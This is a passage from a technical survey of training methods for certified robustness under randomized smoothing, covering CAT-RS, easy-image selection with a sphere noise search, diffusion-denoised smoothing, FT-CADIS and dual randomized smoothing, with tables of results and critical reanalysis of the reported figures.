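where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between outputs i and j of the linear network and α is 0.1 or 0.2. They compute the penalty once per epoch, and training takes at most 3.3% longer.

Making the rows of the combined matrix perpendicular does not guarantee a small norm in each layer. But in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the product of the layers' norms fell as α rose. A large α also reduced training accuracy.

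Jin and colleagues plot certified accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the penalty improves it on all four, though they describe the increase in radius as modest. The plots combine all classes, so they don't show the effect on the worst-performing class. They also warn against comparing their results with those for ordinary smoothed classifiers, because adding noise to the weights produces a different classifier. The radii are probably also kept small by using the same σ for weights and inputs, since they choose the largest σ that lowers generalisation by about 2% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets.

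## Choosing images and noise draws by confidence

The consistency loss penalizes disagreement equally for every image, including images whose noisy copies the base classifier mostly gets wrong. A training method can instead treat each image according to p_y, the share of its noisy copies that the classifier labels correctly, which is easy to estimate during training. CAT-RS (confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing) uses p_y to decide which noise draws the network trains on. Sun and colleagues also use it to decide which images stay in the training set.

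### Training on the easiest draws

In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin argue that Gaussian training has opposite problems on images with low and high p_y. If p_y is low, some noisy copies may be too obscured to classify, and the network can fit them only by memorising the noise. If p_y is close to 1, training rarely samples the noise draws that cause errors.

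For images with low p_y, CAT-RS leaves out the hardest draws. It takes m noise draws (four by default), computes the cross-entropy for each and sorts the draws from the smallest loss to the largest. It then adds up only the first K losses:

L_low = (1/m) Σ_{i=1}^{K} CE( s(x + z_π(i)), y ),

where π(i) is the index of the draw with the i-th smallest loss. The sum is divided by m and not by K, so an image with few selected draws also counts for less in the update.

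To choose K, the algorithm counts the correctly classified draws, divides by m to get an estimate p̂ of p_y, and then samples K from a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability p̂. Correct draws usually have the smallest losses, so if K were simply the number of correct draws, L_low would rarely include a misclassified draw, and the network would learn little from its errors.

CAT-RS also sets K to at least 1. Early in training, p̂ is often 0 because the network has not learned anything yet, and an image with K = 0 would never contribute to the loss. On ImageNet this minimum is not enough, because an untrained network classifies only about one copy in a thousand correctly. CAT-RS therefore takes the success probability on ImageNet from a network that has already finished Gaussian training.

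### Searching for the worst noise

For images with high p_y, CAT-RS searches for noise that causes errors. It starts from each draw zᵢ and takes T gradient steps of length 2ε/T, staying within a distance ε of zᵢ. The loss uses only the worst result over all m draws:

L_high = max_i max_{‖zᵢ* − zᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε} KL( ŷ ‖ s(x + zᵢ*) ).

The target ŷ is a soft label. A separate network, trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, classifies 10,000 noisy copies of the image, and ŷ is the share of votes for each class.

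With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises, so noisy copies can all be correct and still have very different scores. A soft label of 0.95 pushes every copy toward the same probabilities. This applies the idea behind consistency regularisation to the worst draw. But if the separate network classifies all 10,000 copies correctly, ŷ equals the ordinary label. This may happen often, since that network trained on the same images.

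After the search, CAT-RS shifts and rescales the noise so that its coordinates have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the original draw. This also restores the draw's exact length, because a vector's squared length is d times the sum of the squared mean and the variance of its coordinates.

### The switch between the losses

The full loss is

L = L_low + λ · 1[K = m] · L_high.

The worst-noise loss applies only when K equals m, meaning L_low already includes every draw. The weight λ scales the worst-noise loss.

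As an example, take the four noisy copies from the MACER example, on which the network gave the cat probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.37. Three copies are correct, so p̂ = 0.75. The cross-entropies are 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.99, and Gaussian training would average them to 0.29. In CAT-RS the loss depends on the random K:

| K | Probability | L_low | Worst-noise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5% | 0.005 | off |
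| 2 | 21% | 0.018 | off |
| 3 | 42% | 0.044 | off |
| 4 | 32% | 0.293 | on |

The misclassified copy therefore enters L_low in about a third of such cases, and the worst-noise loss is then on as well. Suppose the soft label is 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for deer, and the search changes the network's output on the fourth copy to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The divergence is 1.77. If none of the other three searches gives a higher value, the total loss with λ = 1 is 2.06, most of it from the fourth copy.

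The random K also makes the switch gradual. With m = 4, the worst-noise loss applies in 97% of training steps for an image with p_y = 0.99, 75% for p_y = 0.9 and 17% for p_y = 0.5. CAT-RS therefore still trains adversarially on harder images, but less often.

### Which parts of CAT-RS matter

Jeong, Kim and Shin tested the parts of the loss on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using a 20-layer network and 1,000 test images. Certified accuracies are in per cent:

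| Loss | ACR | r = 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.523 | 66.2 | 21.3 | 7.9 |
| L_low only | 0.508 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| L_high only | 0.685 | 55.2 | 34.8 | 26.5 |
| Gaussian + L_high, always on | 0.694 | 62.4 | 34.4 | 22.5 |
| L_low + L_high, always on | 0.706 | 59.7 | 35.5 | 23.6 |
| CAT-RS | 0.710 | 57.7 | 36.2 | 25.3 |

Almost all of the gain comes from searching for the worst noise. Replacing the Gaussian loss with L_low adds 0.012 to the ACR, and the switch adds 0.004.

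Turning off the worst-noise loss for low-confidence images is meant to protect accuracy on them, but it lowers accuracy at r = 0 by 2 points. Using L_low instead of the Gaussian loss lowers it by nearly 3. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance may explain some of these drops, but the experiment gives no sign that confidence-aware selection protects the harder images.

The details of L_high matter a little more. Averaging the loss over the searched draws instead of taking the worst gave an ACR of 0.694. Using ordinary labels gave 0.701, and using the network's own average prediction as the soft label gave 0.694.

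The choice of λ has a clear effect. On MNIST at σ = 1, Jeong, Kim and Shin report:

| λ | ACR | r = 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.670 | 96.6 | 35.7 | 12.2 |
| 0.12 | 1.784 | 95.3 | 43.8 | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.819 | 94.1 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
| 1 | 1.831 | 93.2 | 47.2 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 1.816 | 91.6 | 48.0 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 1.777 | 87.2 | 48.4 | 33.4 |

Increasing λ raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the ACR peaks at λ = 1. Jeong, Kim and Shin conclude that this trade-off is better than SmoothMix's. Their conclusion holds at radius 2.0, where CAT-RS certifies 46.2% and SmoothMix 44.9% when both have about 94% accuracy at r = 0. But at radius 2.5, SmoothMix is slightly ahead, with 28.7% against 28.1%.

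On CIFAR-10, ACR was 0.661 with one noise draw, 0.684 with two, 0.710 with four and 0.697 with eight. Accuracy at r = 0 fell from 61.2% with two draws to 54.7% with eight, perhaps because the worst of eight searched draws is harder than the worst of two. The certified accuracies listed for one draw must be a mistake, because they are identical to those for Gaussian training and imply an ACR of about 0.52, not 0.661.

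Training on CIFAR-10 took 25.3 hours on one graphics card, slightly longer than SmoothAdv and about three times as long as consistency regularisation. This figure seems to exclude the time spent computing the soft labels, because Jeong, Kim and Shin attribute the extra time over consistency regularisation to the larger m and the search. Computing the labels by classifying 10,000 copies of each of the 50,000 training images would take about 21 hours at the speed of Cohen and colleagues' certification runs. However, the labels can be reused for every noise level, and far fewer copies would probably be enough.

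### Corrupted images

Jeong, Kim and Shin also tested CAT-RS on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 types of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. They used networks trained at σ = 0.25 and 100 images for each combination of corruption type and severity. CAT-RS had the highest mean ACR at 0.475, followed by SmoothAdv at 0.447. Gaussian training had a mean ACR of 0.343.

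Most of this advantage already exists on ordinary test images, where CAT-RS has an ACR of 0.562 and Gaussian training has 0.424. The gap is 0.138 on ordinary images and 0.132 on corrupted ones. CAT-RS keeps 85% of its ACR under corruption, compared with 81% for Gaussian training and 82% for SmoothAdv, so its radii are only slightly more resistant to corruption.

Accuracy at r = 0 is better evidence of a separate benefit. The two networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary images (76.3% for CAT-RS and 76.6% for Gaussian training), but on corrupted images CAT-RS is 70.1% accurate and Gaussian training 64.4%. However, CAT-RS is slightly less accurate than Gaussian training on images with fog or reduced contrast. Jeong, Kim and Shin attribute the improvement to adjusting the loss for each image, but they did not test the parts of CAT-RS separately on corrupted images.

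### Three changes to Gaussian training

Sun and colleagues tested whether concentrating on easy images is enough to reproduce the ACR gains of more elaborate methods. They kept the cross-entropy loss of Gaussian training and changed which images and noise draws go into it.

**Discarding images.** The network first trains normally for 60 or 70 of its 150 epochs. It then classifies 100 noisy copies of every training image. If it classifies fewer than 40% of an image's copies correctly (50% at σ = 0.25), that image is permanently removed from the training set. On CIFAR-10, 91% of the images remain at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1. The number of gradient steps stays the same, so the remaining images appear more often.

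**Reweighting images.** Every ten epochs, the network classifies 16 noisy copies of each remaining image. Sun and colleagues turn the number of correct copies into a lower confidence bound p̂, as CERTIFY does, but with a failure probability of 10%. Each image then gets the weight

w = max( 1, Φ⁻¹(p̂) / Φ⁻¹(0.75) ),

and training samples images with replacement in proportion to their weights. The weight is therefore proportional to an estimate of the certified radius, with a minimum of 1.

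As written, the formula gives fairly even weights. An image with all 16 copies correct has p̂ = 0.866 and a weight of 1.64, one with 15 correct has a weight of 1.13, and every other image has a weight of 1. Sun and colleagues explain the value 0.75 as the smallest probability with a positive certified radius. That is true of the observed share, since 12 correct copies out of 16 are just enough, but the bound p̂ only has to exceed 0.5. If the denominator is meant to be the radius estimated from 12 correct copies, the largest weight is about 7. These more uneven weights would make the large effect of reweighting in the experiments easier to explain.

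**Moving the noise.** For each noise draw z₀, the method looks for the closest noise vector of the same length that makes the base classifier wrong:

z* = argmin ‖z − z₀‖₂, over all z with f(x + z) ≠ y and ‖z‖₂ = ‖z₀‖₂.

In practice the search is approximate:

1. If the base classifier mislabels x + z, stop.
2. Otherwise, take a gradient step of fixed length that raises the loss.
3. Rescale z to the length of z₀, and repeat for at most T steps.

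The search leaves misclassified draws unchanged. Easy images change most because the network initially classifies almost all of their draws correctly. If the search runs out of steps, the network trains on a draw that it still classifies correctly but with less confidence.

### Whether equal density justifies the search

Sun and colleagues justify searching the whole sphere by proving that two Gaussian noise vectors of equal length have equal density, since the density depends only on length. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that the noise chosen by the search follows a Gaussian distribution.

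If a procedure replaced every noise draw with a vector of the same length in one fixed direction, each vector would have the same density as the draw it replaced, but all the noise would point the same way. Density is also a poor guide to typical noise because it is highest at the clean image, far from the thin shell where the draws lie.

The search greatly changes the noise distribution. If an image has p_y = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 and the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, as in the worst case for the certificate, the boundary is 1.16 from the image. Sun and colleagues use six steps of length 0.25 at this noise level, so the search can move a draw by about 1.5. About 75% of draws can therefore reach the boundary, whereas only 1% of Gaussian draws lie beyond it. The network then trains mostly on a region that CERTIFY rarely samples.

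This can still be useful, because rare errors are what limits the radius of an easy image. But the benefit comes from training on unlikely noise, and the theorem would justify searching any distance along the sphere. Sun and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 show that distance matters:

| Number of steps | ACR | r = 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.719 | 66.2 | 36.2 | 21.8 |
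| 4 | 0.752 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 26.3 |
| 6 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 0.748 | 57.0 | 38.7 | 29.2 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 54.1 | 37.8 | 29.5 |

Longer steps reduce the ACR more. With six steps, it fell to 0.703 at a step length of 0.5 and to 0.533 at a step length of 2. A long step can go well past the nearest error, so the drop reflects how accurately the search finds that error as well as how far it reaches.

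### What each search moves

SmoothAdv, CAT-RS and the sphere search all train on points that gradients have made harder, but they move different things:

| Method | What moves | Limit | What the moved draws contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | The image, so all m noisy copies shift together | Distance ε from the image | All m copies, with the original label |
| CAT-RS | Each noise draw separately | Distance ε from the draw | Only the worst draw, with a soft label, when K = m |
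| Sphere search | Each correctly classified draw separately | T steps along its sphere | All m draws, with the original label |

With one noise draw per image, shifting the image and shifting the noise give the same point, so SmoothAdv and CAT-RS search almost the same region. With several draws, SmoothAdv has to find one shift that does harm on average, while CAT-RS and the sphere search can move each draw towards its own nearest error. The noise in SmoothAdv also stays roughly Gaussian around the shifted image, whereas the noise in the other two methods is not Gaussian around any image.

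In practice, the search by Sun and colleagues can move a noise draw only modestly farther than CAT-RS can, although they present the sphere as a much larger search space than the small ball in CAT-RS. At σ = 0.5, their search can move a draw by about 1.5, and CAT-RS can move it by about 1. CAT-RS also restores the length of each draw, so both methods end on the same sphere. Keeping the length fixed probably makes little difference, since shifts this small barely change it.

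### How much each change adds

Sun and colleagues tested every combination of their three changes on CIFAR-10. The results at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracies in per cent, were:

| Training | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, in this comparison | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian, in the main results | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Discarding | 0.627 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
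| Reweighting | 0.662 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 16.2 |
| Sphere search | 0.701 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 34.5 | 22.1 |
| Discarding + reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 |
| Discarding + sphere search | 0.731 | 63.4 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 24.4 |
| Reweighting + sphere search | 0.741 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.6 | 29.1 |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The two Gaussian rows differ because the main results use four noise draws per image. The row with 0.525 matches the published figures for training with one draw. All the modified versions appear to use four, so 0.562 is the fairer baseline. Relative to that baseline, discarding adds 0.065 to the ACR, reweighting 0.100, the sphere search 0.139 and all three together 0.198. Discarding a fifth of the training images leaves accuracy at r = 0 almost unchanged from the four-draw row, although it seems to raise accuracy by nearly 3 points when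 compared with the one-draw row.

Discarding and reweighting have overlapping effects because both shift training towards images with high p_y, so adding discarding to reweighting raises the ACR by only 0.010. Adding the sphere search to either one raises the ACR much more, mostly at large radii, but it also accounts for most of the accuracy lost at r = 0. These gains are therefore on images that were already easy.

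All three changes together raise the ACR more at σ = 1 (from 0.534 to 0.844) than at σ = 0.25 (from 0.486 to 0.564). At σ = 1, reweighting alone gives about the same ACR (0.695) as the sphere search alone (0.690).

The results are stable across training runs, with three runs at σ = 0.5 giving a mean ACR of 0.759 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The timing of discarding matters moderately. Discarding images at epoch 70 gave an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.738 at epoch 50 or epoch 130. Discarding too early removes images that the network would still have learned. The exact threshold matters less, and every value Sun and colleagues tried gave an ACR between 0.740 and 0.760.

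### The ImageNet test

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues left out reweighting to save time. A network that had already finished Gaussian training picked the images to discard before training began. They measured success by how much of the best earlier gain over Gaussian training their method recovered:

| Noise level | Gaussian | Best earlier method | Sun and colleagues | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
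| σ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.532 (SmoothAdv) | 0.529 | 94.6% |
| σ = 0.50 | 0.733 | 0.846 (SmoothMix) | 0.842 | 96.5% |
| σ = 1.00 | 0.875 | 1.071 (CAT-RS) | 1.042 | 85.2% |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because at the two lower noise levels the method is within 0.004 of the best earlier result, a difference too small to measure with the usual 500 test images. The comparison at σ = 0.25 also leaves out MACER, for which Zhai and colleagues reported 0.544. The recovered share would be about 78% against that figure.

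It is also unclear how much of the ImageNet gain comes from discarding hard images, because Sun and colleagues did not test discarding and the sphere search separately on that dataset. The threshold for discarding was 20% correct copies at the two lower noise levels and 10% at σ = 1, so many images with p_y below one half stayed in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the search contributed more than discarding at every noise level, and it may account for most of the gain on ImageNet too.

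## Training on denoised images and at several noise levels

The objectives so far all train a network to classify noisy images. Denoised smoothing removes most of the noise before the image reaches the classifier, so it can certify a classifier trained only on clean images. The certified radii depend on the quality of the denoised images, and later methods train the classifier on these images.

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

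Salman and a different group of colleagues proposed denoised smoothing in 2020. They put a denoiser D, a network that estimates the clean image behind a noisy one, in front of an image classifier h. The base classifier is now the pair:

f(x + z) = h( D(x + z) ).

The certificate stays the same because Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any function f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The theorem also covers any inputs an attacker finds that confuse the denoiser, because p_A is measured on the output of the whole chain. CERTIFY adds noise as before and passes each noisy copy through both networks.

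A large radius still requires a high p_A, so the denoiser has to return images that h recognises. One way to train it is to minimise the squared error, ‖D(x + z) − x‖², averaged over images and noise draws. The alternative is a stability loss,

CE( h(D(x + z)), h(x) ),

which compares the prediction on the denoised image with the prediction on the clean one. The weights of h stay fixed, and the gradient passes through h to the denoiser. Squared error counts every pixel equally, whereas the stability loss penalises only the errors that affect the prediction. Salman and colleagues got better results with the stability loss, according to Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*.

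Even so, classifiers with these first denoisers certified fewer images than Gaussian training did, especially on ImageNet.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it gradually. Such a model trains on images with many different amounts of noise. At time step t, its input is

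x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with ε ∼ N(0, I),

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Smoothing produces x + σε instead, with the image at full strength. Multiplying this by √ᾱ_t gives the diffusion model's input exactly, provided that

σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t, or ᾱ_t = 1 / (1 + σ²).

One then looks up the time step with this value of ᾱ_t, rescales the noisy image and passes it to the model. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which doubles the noise level. The usual σ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 therefore become 0.5, 1 and 2, which correspond to ᾱ_t values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

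To generate an image, a diffusion model takes many small steps, each with its own pass through the network. That would be very slow here, because CERTIFY has to denoise every one of its thousands of noisy copies. The errors of the individual steps also accumulate, and the result can end up far from the original image. Carlini and colleagues therefore use a single step. The network returns an estimate e of the noise, and the denoised image is

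x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e ) / √ᾱ_t.

This approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so details the noise has hidden tend to be blurred.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, list the following certified accuracies, in per cent, with the best noise level at each radius:

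| Method | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 33 | 14 | 6 | – |
| Diffusion model, classifier unchanged | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |

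The diffusion version beats SmoothAdv at small radii on both datasets, even though its classifier was not trained on noisy images. At larger radii it is about level on ImageNet and behind on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet comparison slightly understates the diffusion version's performance, because Carlini and colleagues certified each image with N = 10,000 noisy copies, while the methods without a denoiser used 100,000. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.5 allows only 3 errors in 10,000 copies, but about 100 in 100,000.

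However, the networks differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier has 305 million parameters and their denoiser has another 552 million, while the ResNet-50 behind many of the earlier results has 26 million. For CIFAR-10, they used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on a much larger set of photographs.

For a fairer test, Hedayatnia and colleagues put the same CIFAR-10 diffusion model in front of a 110-layer residual network, the type Cohen and colleagues had used, without changing the classifier. The combination had certified accuracies of 61.4%, 45.2%, 30.6% and 23.0% at the four radii, almost the same as Gaussian training. The test covered only 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model makes noise training unnecessary but does not by itself outperform it. The higher accuracies in the table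 seem to come mainly from the larger classifier and its extra training data.

### How denoised images differ from natural ones

Substituting the formula for x_t into the one for the denoised image gives

x̂ = x + σ(ε − e).

The denoised image is the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of nearly 28. If the estimate is off by a tenth of that length, the denoised image lies about 2.8 from the original, which is more than any radius CERTIFY can return at this noise level.

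Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, denoised them, and measured how far the results were from the originals, using ℓ2 distance and a metric designed to match human judgements of similarity. Both distances increased with σ. The researchers call this change covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs no longer follow the distribution it was trained on.

Some denoised images also show the wrong object, usually because the noise has hidden the features that identified the original. Carlini and colleagues call this hallucination, and Jang and colleagues show ImageNet examples at σ = 1. Training on denoised images can help a classifier adapt to blur and odd textures, but if the object has changed, training with the original label teaches the classifier to mislabel the new object.

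The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy on denoised images:

L = (1/m) Σᵢ CE( s(x̂ᵢ), y ), with x̂ᵢ = D(x + zᵢ),

where s now stands for the softmax probabilities of the image classifier. This is Gaussian training with a denoising step in between. On CIFAR-10 it raised the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' transformer by 2.5 to 3.4 points at the four radii. With the 110-layer network, the gains were much larger, from 8 points at radius 0.25 to 20 at radius 1.0.

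The fine-tuned 110-layer network had a certified accuracy of 42.8% at radius 1.0, compared with 35.5% for the much larger fine-tuned transformer. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error from using 500 test images. The fine-tuning recipes may have differed, so comparing methods within one study is safer than comparing them across the two studies.

### FT-CADIS

Jang and colleagues' method, FT-CADIS, tries to avoid training on denoised images that have lost their class. It takes m noise draws, denoises each noisy copy, and keeps the denoised images that the classifier currently labels correctly. With S for the set of draws that pass this test, the first part of the loss is

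L_select = (1/m) Σ_{i ∈ S} CE( s(x̂ᵢ), y ).

If no denoised copy of an image passes, the method keeps the copy with the lowest cross-entropy, so that every image contributes to training. The classifier repeats the selection at every training step because, before it adapts, it rejects many denoised copies that still show the right object.

The second part looks for the worst nearby image, but only when all m denoised images have passed:

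L_worst = 1[ |S| = m ] · max_i max_{‖u − x̂ᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε} KL( s(u), ŷ ).

The target ŷ is the classifier's average prediction over the m denoised images, and the total loss is L_select + λL_worst. This structure comes from CAT-RS, but CAT-RS keeps a random number of draws and searches over the noise, whereas FT-CADIS searches around the denoised image. The FT-CADIS search therefore needs no gradient through the denoiser, but it can end at an image that the denoiser would never produce.

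If the classifier labels three of four denoised cat images as cats and the fourth as a dog, the loss adds the cross-entropies of the first three and divides by four. Training also skips the worst-case search in this case.

On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues used four draws, four search steps and a limit ε of 0.25, which they raised to 0.5 when training at σ = 1. On ImageNet, they used two draws and one step, and trained only 0.9 million of the classifier's 87 million parameters using LoRA, which adds a small low-rank correction to some of the weight matrices.

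FT-CADIS used the same CIFAR-10 transformer and denoiser that Carlini and colleagues had fine-tuned, and raised certified accuracy from 79.3% to 80.3% at radius 0.25, from 48.7% to 54.5% at 0.75, and from 35.5% to 39.9% at 1.0. At radius 1.5 it reached 23.5%, still below SmoothAdv's 29%.

The ImageNet gains look larger:

| Method | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, classifier unchanged | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
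| FT-CADIS | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 |

But Carlini and colleagues did not fine-tune their ImageNet classifier, so these gains include whatever plain fine-tuning would have added. FT-CADIS did use a smaller classifier, with 87 million parameters compared with 305 million, which makes the result more impressive.

### What the selection does

Jang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1:

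| Loss | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all denoised images | 0.633 | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| The same plus L_worst | 0.726 | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| FT-CADIS | 0.784 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| FT-CADIS with L_worst always on | 0.374 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The worst-case loss adds 0.093 to the ACR and the selection another 0.058. The selection lowers accuracy at r = 0 by more than 4 points and raises it only at radii of 0.5 and above, although it was meant to protect accuracy by keeping false labels out of training. Discarding hard images has much the same effect in training without a denoiser. The selection test is also a crude way to detect hallucination, since an image fails whenever the classifier is wrong, even if a person could still see the right object.

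Applying the worst-case loss to every image makes training fail. Jang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial images that have lost their meaning. Another likely cause is that the target ŷ comes from the classifier rather than the true label. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image always matches its own average, so its worst-case loss is zero. The flat 10% accuracy suggests that training produced such a classifier. When the loss applies only to images with all m copies correct, the target favours the true class, so training is less likely to settle on a constant answer.

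Repeating the selection during training makes a big difference at high noise. When Jang and colleagues had the original classifier choose the images only once, the ACR at σ = 1 was 0.626, no better than with plain cross-entropy. Repeated selection raised it to 0.783. At σ = 0.25, where denoised images are closer to natural ones, the gain was only 0.010. The other choices in the worst-case loss have little effect. At σ = 0.5, using the true label as the target lowered the ACR from 0.806 to 0.802, and averaging over the searched images lowered it to 0.792.

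### Searching for noise that the denoiser misjudges

Hedayatnia and colleagues search over the noise instead of the denoised image. Write x̂(ε) for the image that comes out when ε is the noise that goes in. Their objective is

min over classifiers of E[ max_ε −log s_y( x̂(ε) ) ].

Finding the true maximum is not feasible, so they start from a random draw and improve it:

1. Draw ε₀ from N(0, I), add it to the image and denoise the result.
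2. Compute the cross-entropy and its gradient with respect to the noise, working back through the classifier and the denoiser.
3. Move every coordinate of the noise by η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Add the new noise to the clean image, denoise again and train the classifier on the output.

Most experiments use a single search step, with η = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Every training image comes out of the denoiser, so it contains the kinds of error the denoiser makes. The disadvantage is that each search step needs a backward pass through a large diffusion model.

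A step of 0.1 in each of 3,072 coordinates has a length of 5.5. Standard Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any fixed direction, so CERTIFY will almost never sample noise that far in the direction of the step. The denoiser presumably removes much of the change, which may be why the method works with such a long step.

With the 110-layer network, certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images was:

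| Training of the classifier | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Random denoised images | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Denoised images from the noise search | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Random denoised images account for most of the improvement over the unchanged classifier, and the search adds 4 to 6 points at the three larger radii. At σ = 1, the search raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 23.0% to 27.2% and lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 61.6% to 60.0%.

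On ImageNet, the search raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at radius 0.5, from 59% to 64% at 1.0, from 49% to 56% at 1.5, and only from 39% to 40% at 2.0. These figures come from 100 images, so each percentage point is one image. Accuracy rose at all four radii, but the size of the gains is very uncertain.

The average certified radii (ACRs) that Hedayatnia and colleagues report are not comparable with those of other studies. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, the reported ACR is 1.774, but the certified accuracies in the same row imply only about 1.06. The two figures agree if the reported average covers only correctly classified images. Counting misclassified images as zero also reconciles the figures at the other noise levels. At σ = 0.5, it lowers the ACR from 1.122 to 0.84 for the noise search and from 1.055 to 0.77 for random denoised images.

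An accidental repetition on MNIST gives some idea of how much training runs vary. Hedayatnia and colleagues compared an unlimited search with one that keeps each coordinate of the noise within 0.1 of its starting value. With a single step of 0.1, the limit has no effect, so the two runs should differ only by chance. Their ACRs differed by at most 0.002, but at σ = 0.5 accuracy at r = 0 was 96.0% in one and 95.0% in the other. These runs therefore give little support to the advice to leave the search unlimited.

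### Certifying with a noise level that depends on the input

All these methods fix σ before training, although the best value differs between images. A large σ gives an easy image a large radius but makes a harder one unrecognisable. Choosing σ separately for each image is risky, because an attacker's changes to the image could also alter the chosen σ. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann showed in 2022 that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only slightly between inputs.

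Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by certifying an image only as far as its σ stays the same. They had earlier tested how far training on easy images raises the ACR. Their new method uses two smoothed classifiers. One of them, the variance estimator, looks at the image and picks a noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The other classifies the image at that noise level. Certification works like this:

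1. Run CERTIFY on the variance estimator with a fixed noise level of 1. This returns a choice of σ and a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change.
2. Run CERTIFY on the image classifier with the chosen σ. This returns a class and a radius R_c.
3. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

Within R_σ of the image, every input gets the same σ, so the method is equivalent there to ordinary smoothing with that σ. Ordinary smoothing guarantees the predicted class within R_c of the image. The method's predicted class is therefore guaranteed within the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

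Each run of CERTIFY can fail, and the failure probabilities add up, so Sun and colleagues allow each run a failure probability of half the usual 0.001. This barely reduces the radius. In one of their examples with σ = 1, it falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

However, the variance estimator can severely limit the radius. If an image has R_c = 1.2, the estimator must pick the same σ on at least 88.5% of its own noisy copies of the image to avoid reducing the radius. At only 70%, R_σ and the final radius are both 0.52. Training therefore has to make the estimator consistent as well as accurate.

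### Training the variance estimator

Datasets don't include the right σ for each image, so Sun and colleagues measure it. They certify every training image at each candidate σ with only 100 noisy copies and record the radii R₁, R₂, …. They discard images with a radius of zero at every σ, because these give no reason to prefer one σ over another.

The obvious label is the σ with the largest radius, but mistakes are not equally serious. In an example that Sun and colleagues give, one image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise levels, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A wrong choice costs the first image its whole radius and the second only 0.1. They therefore use soft labels,

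yᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ),

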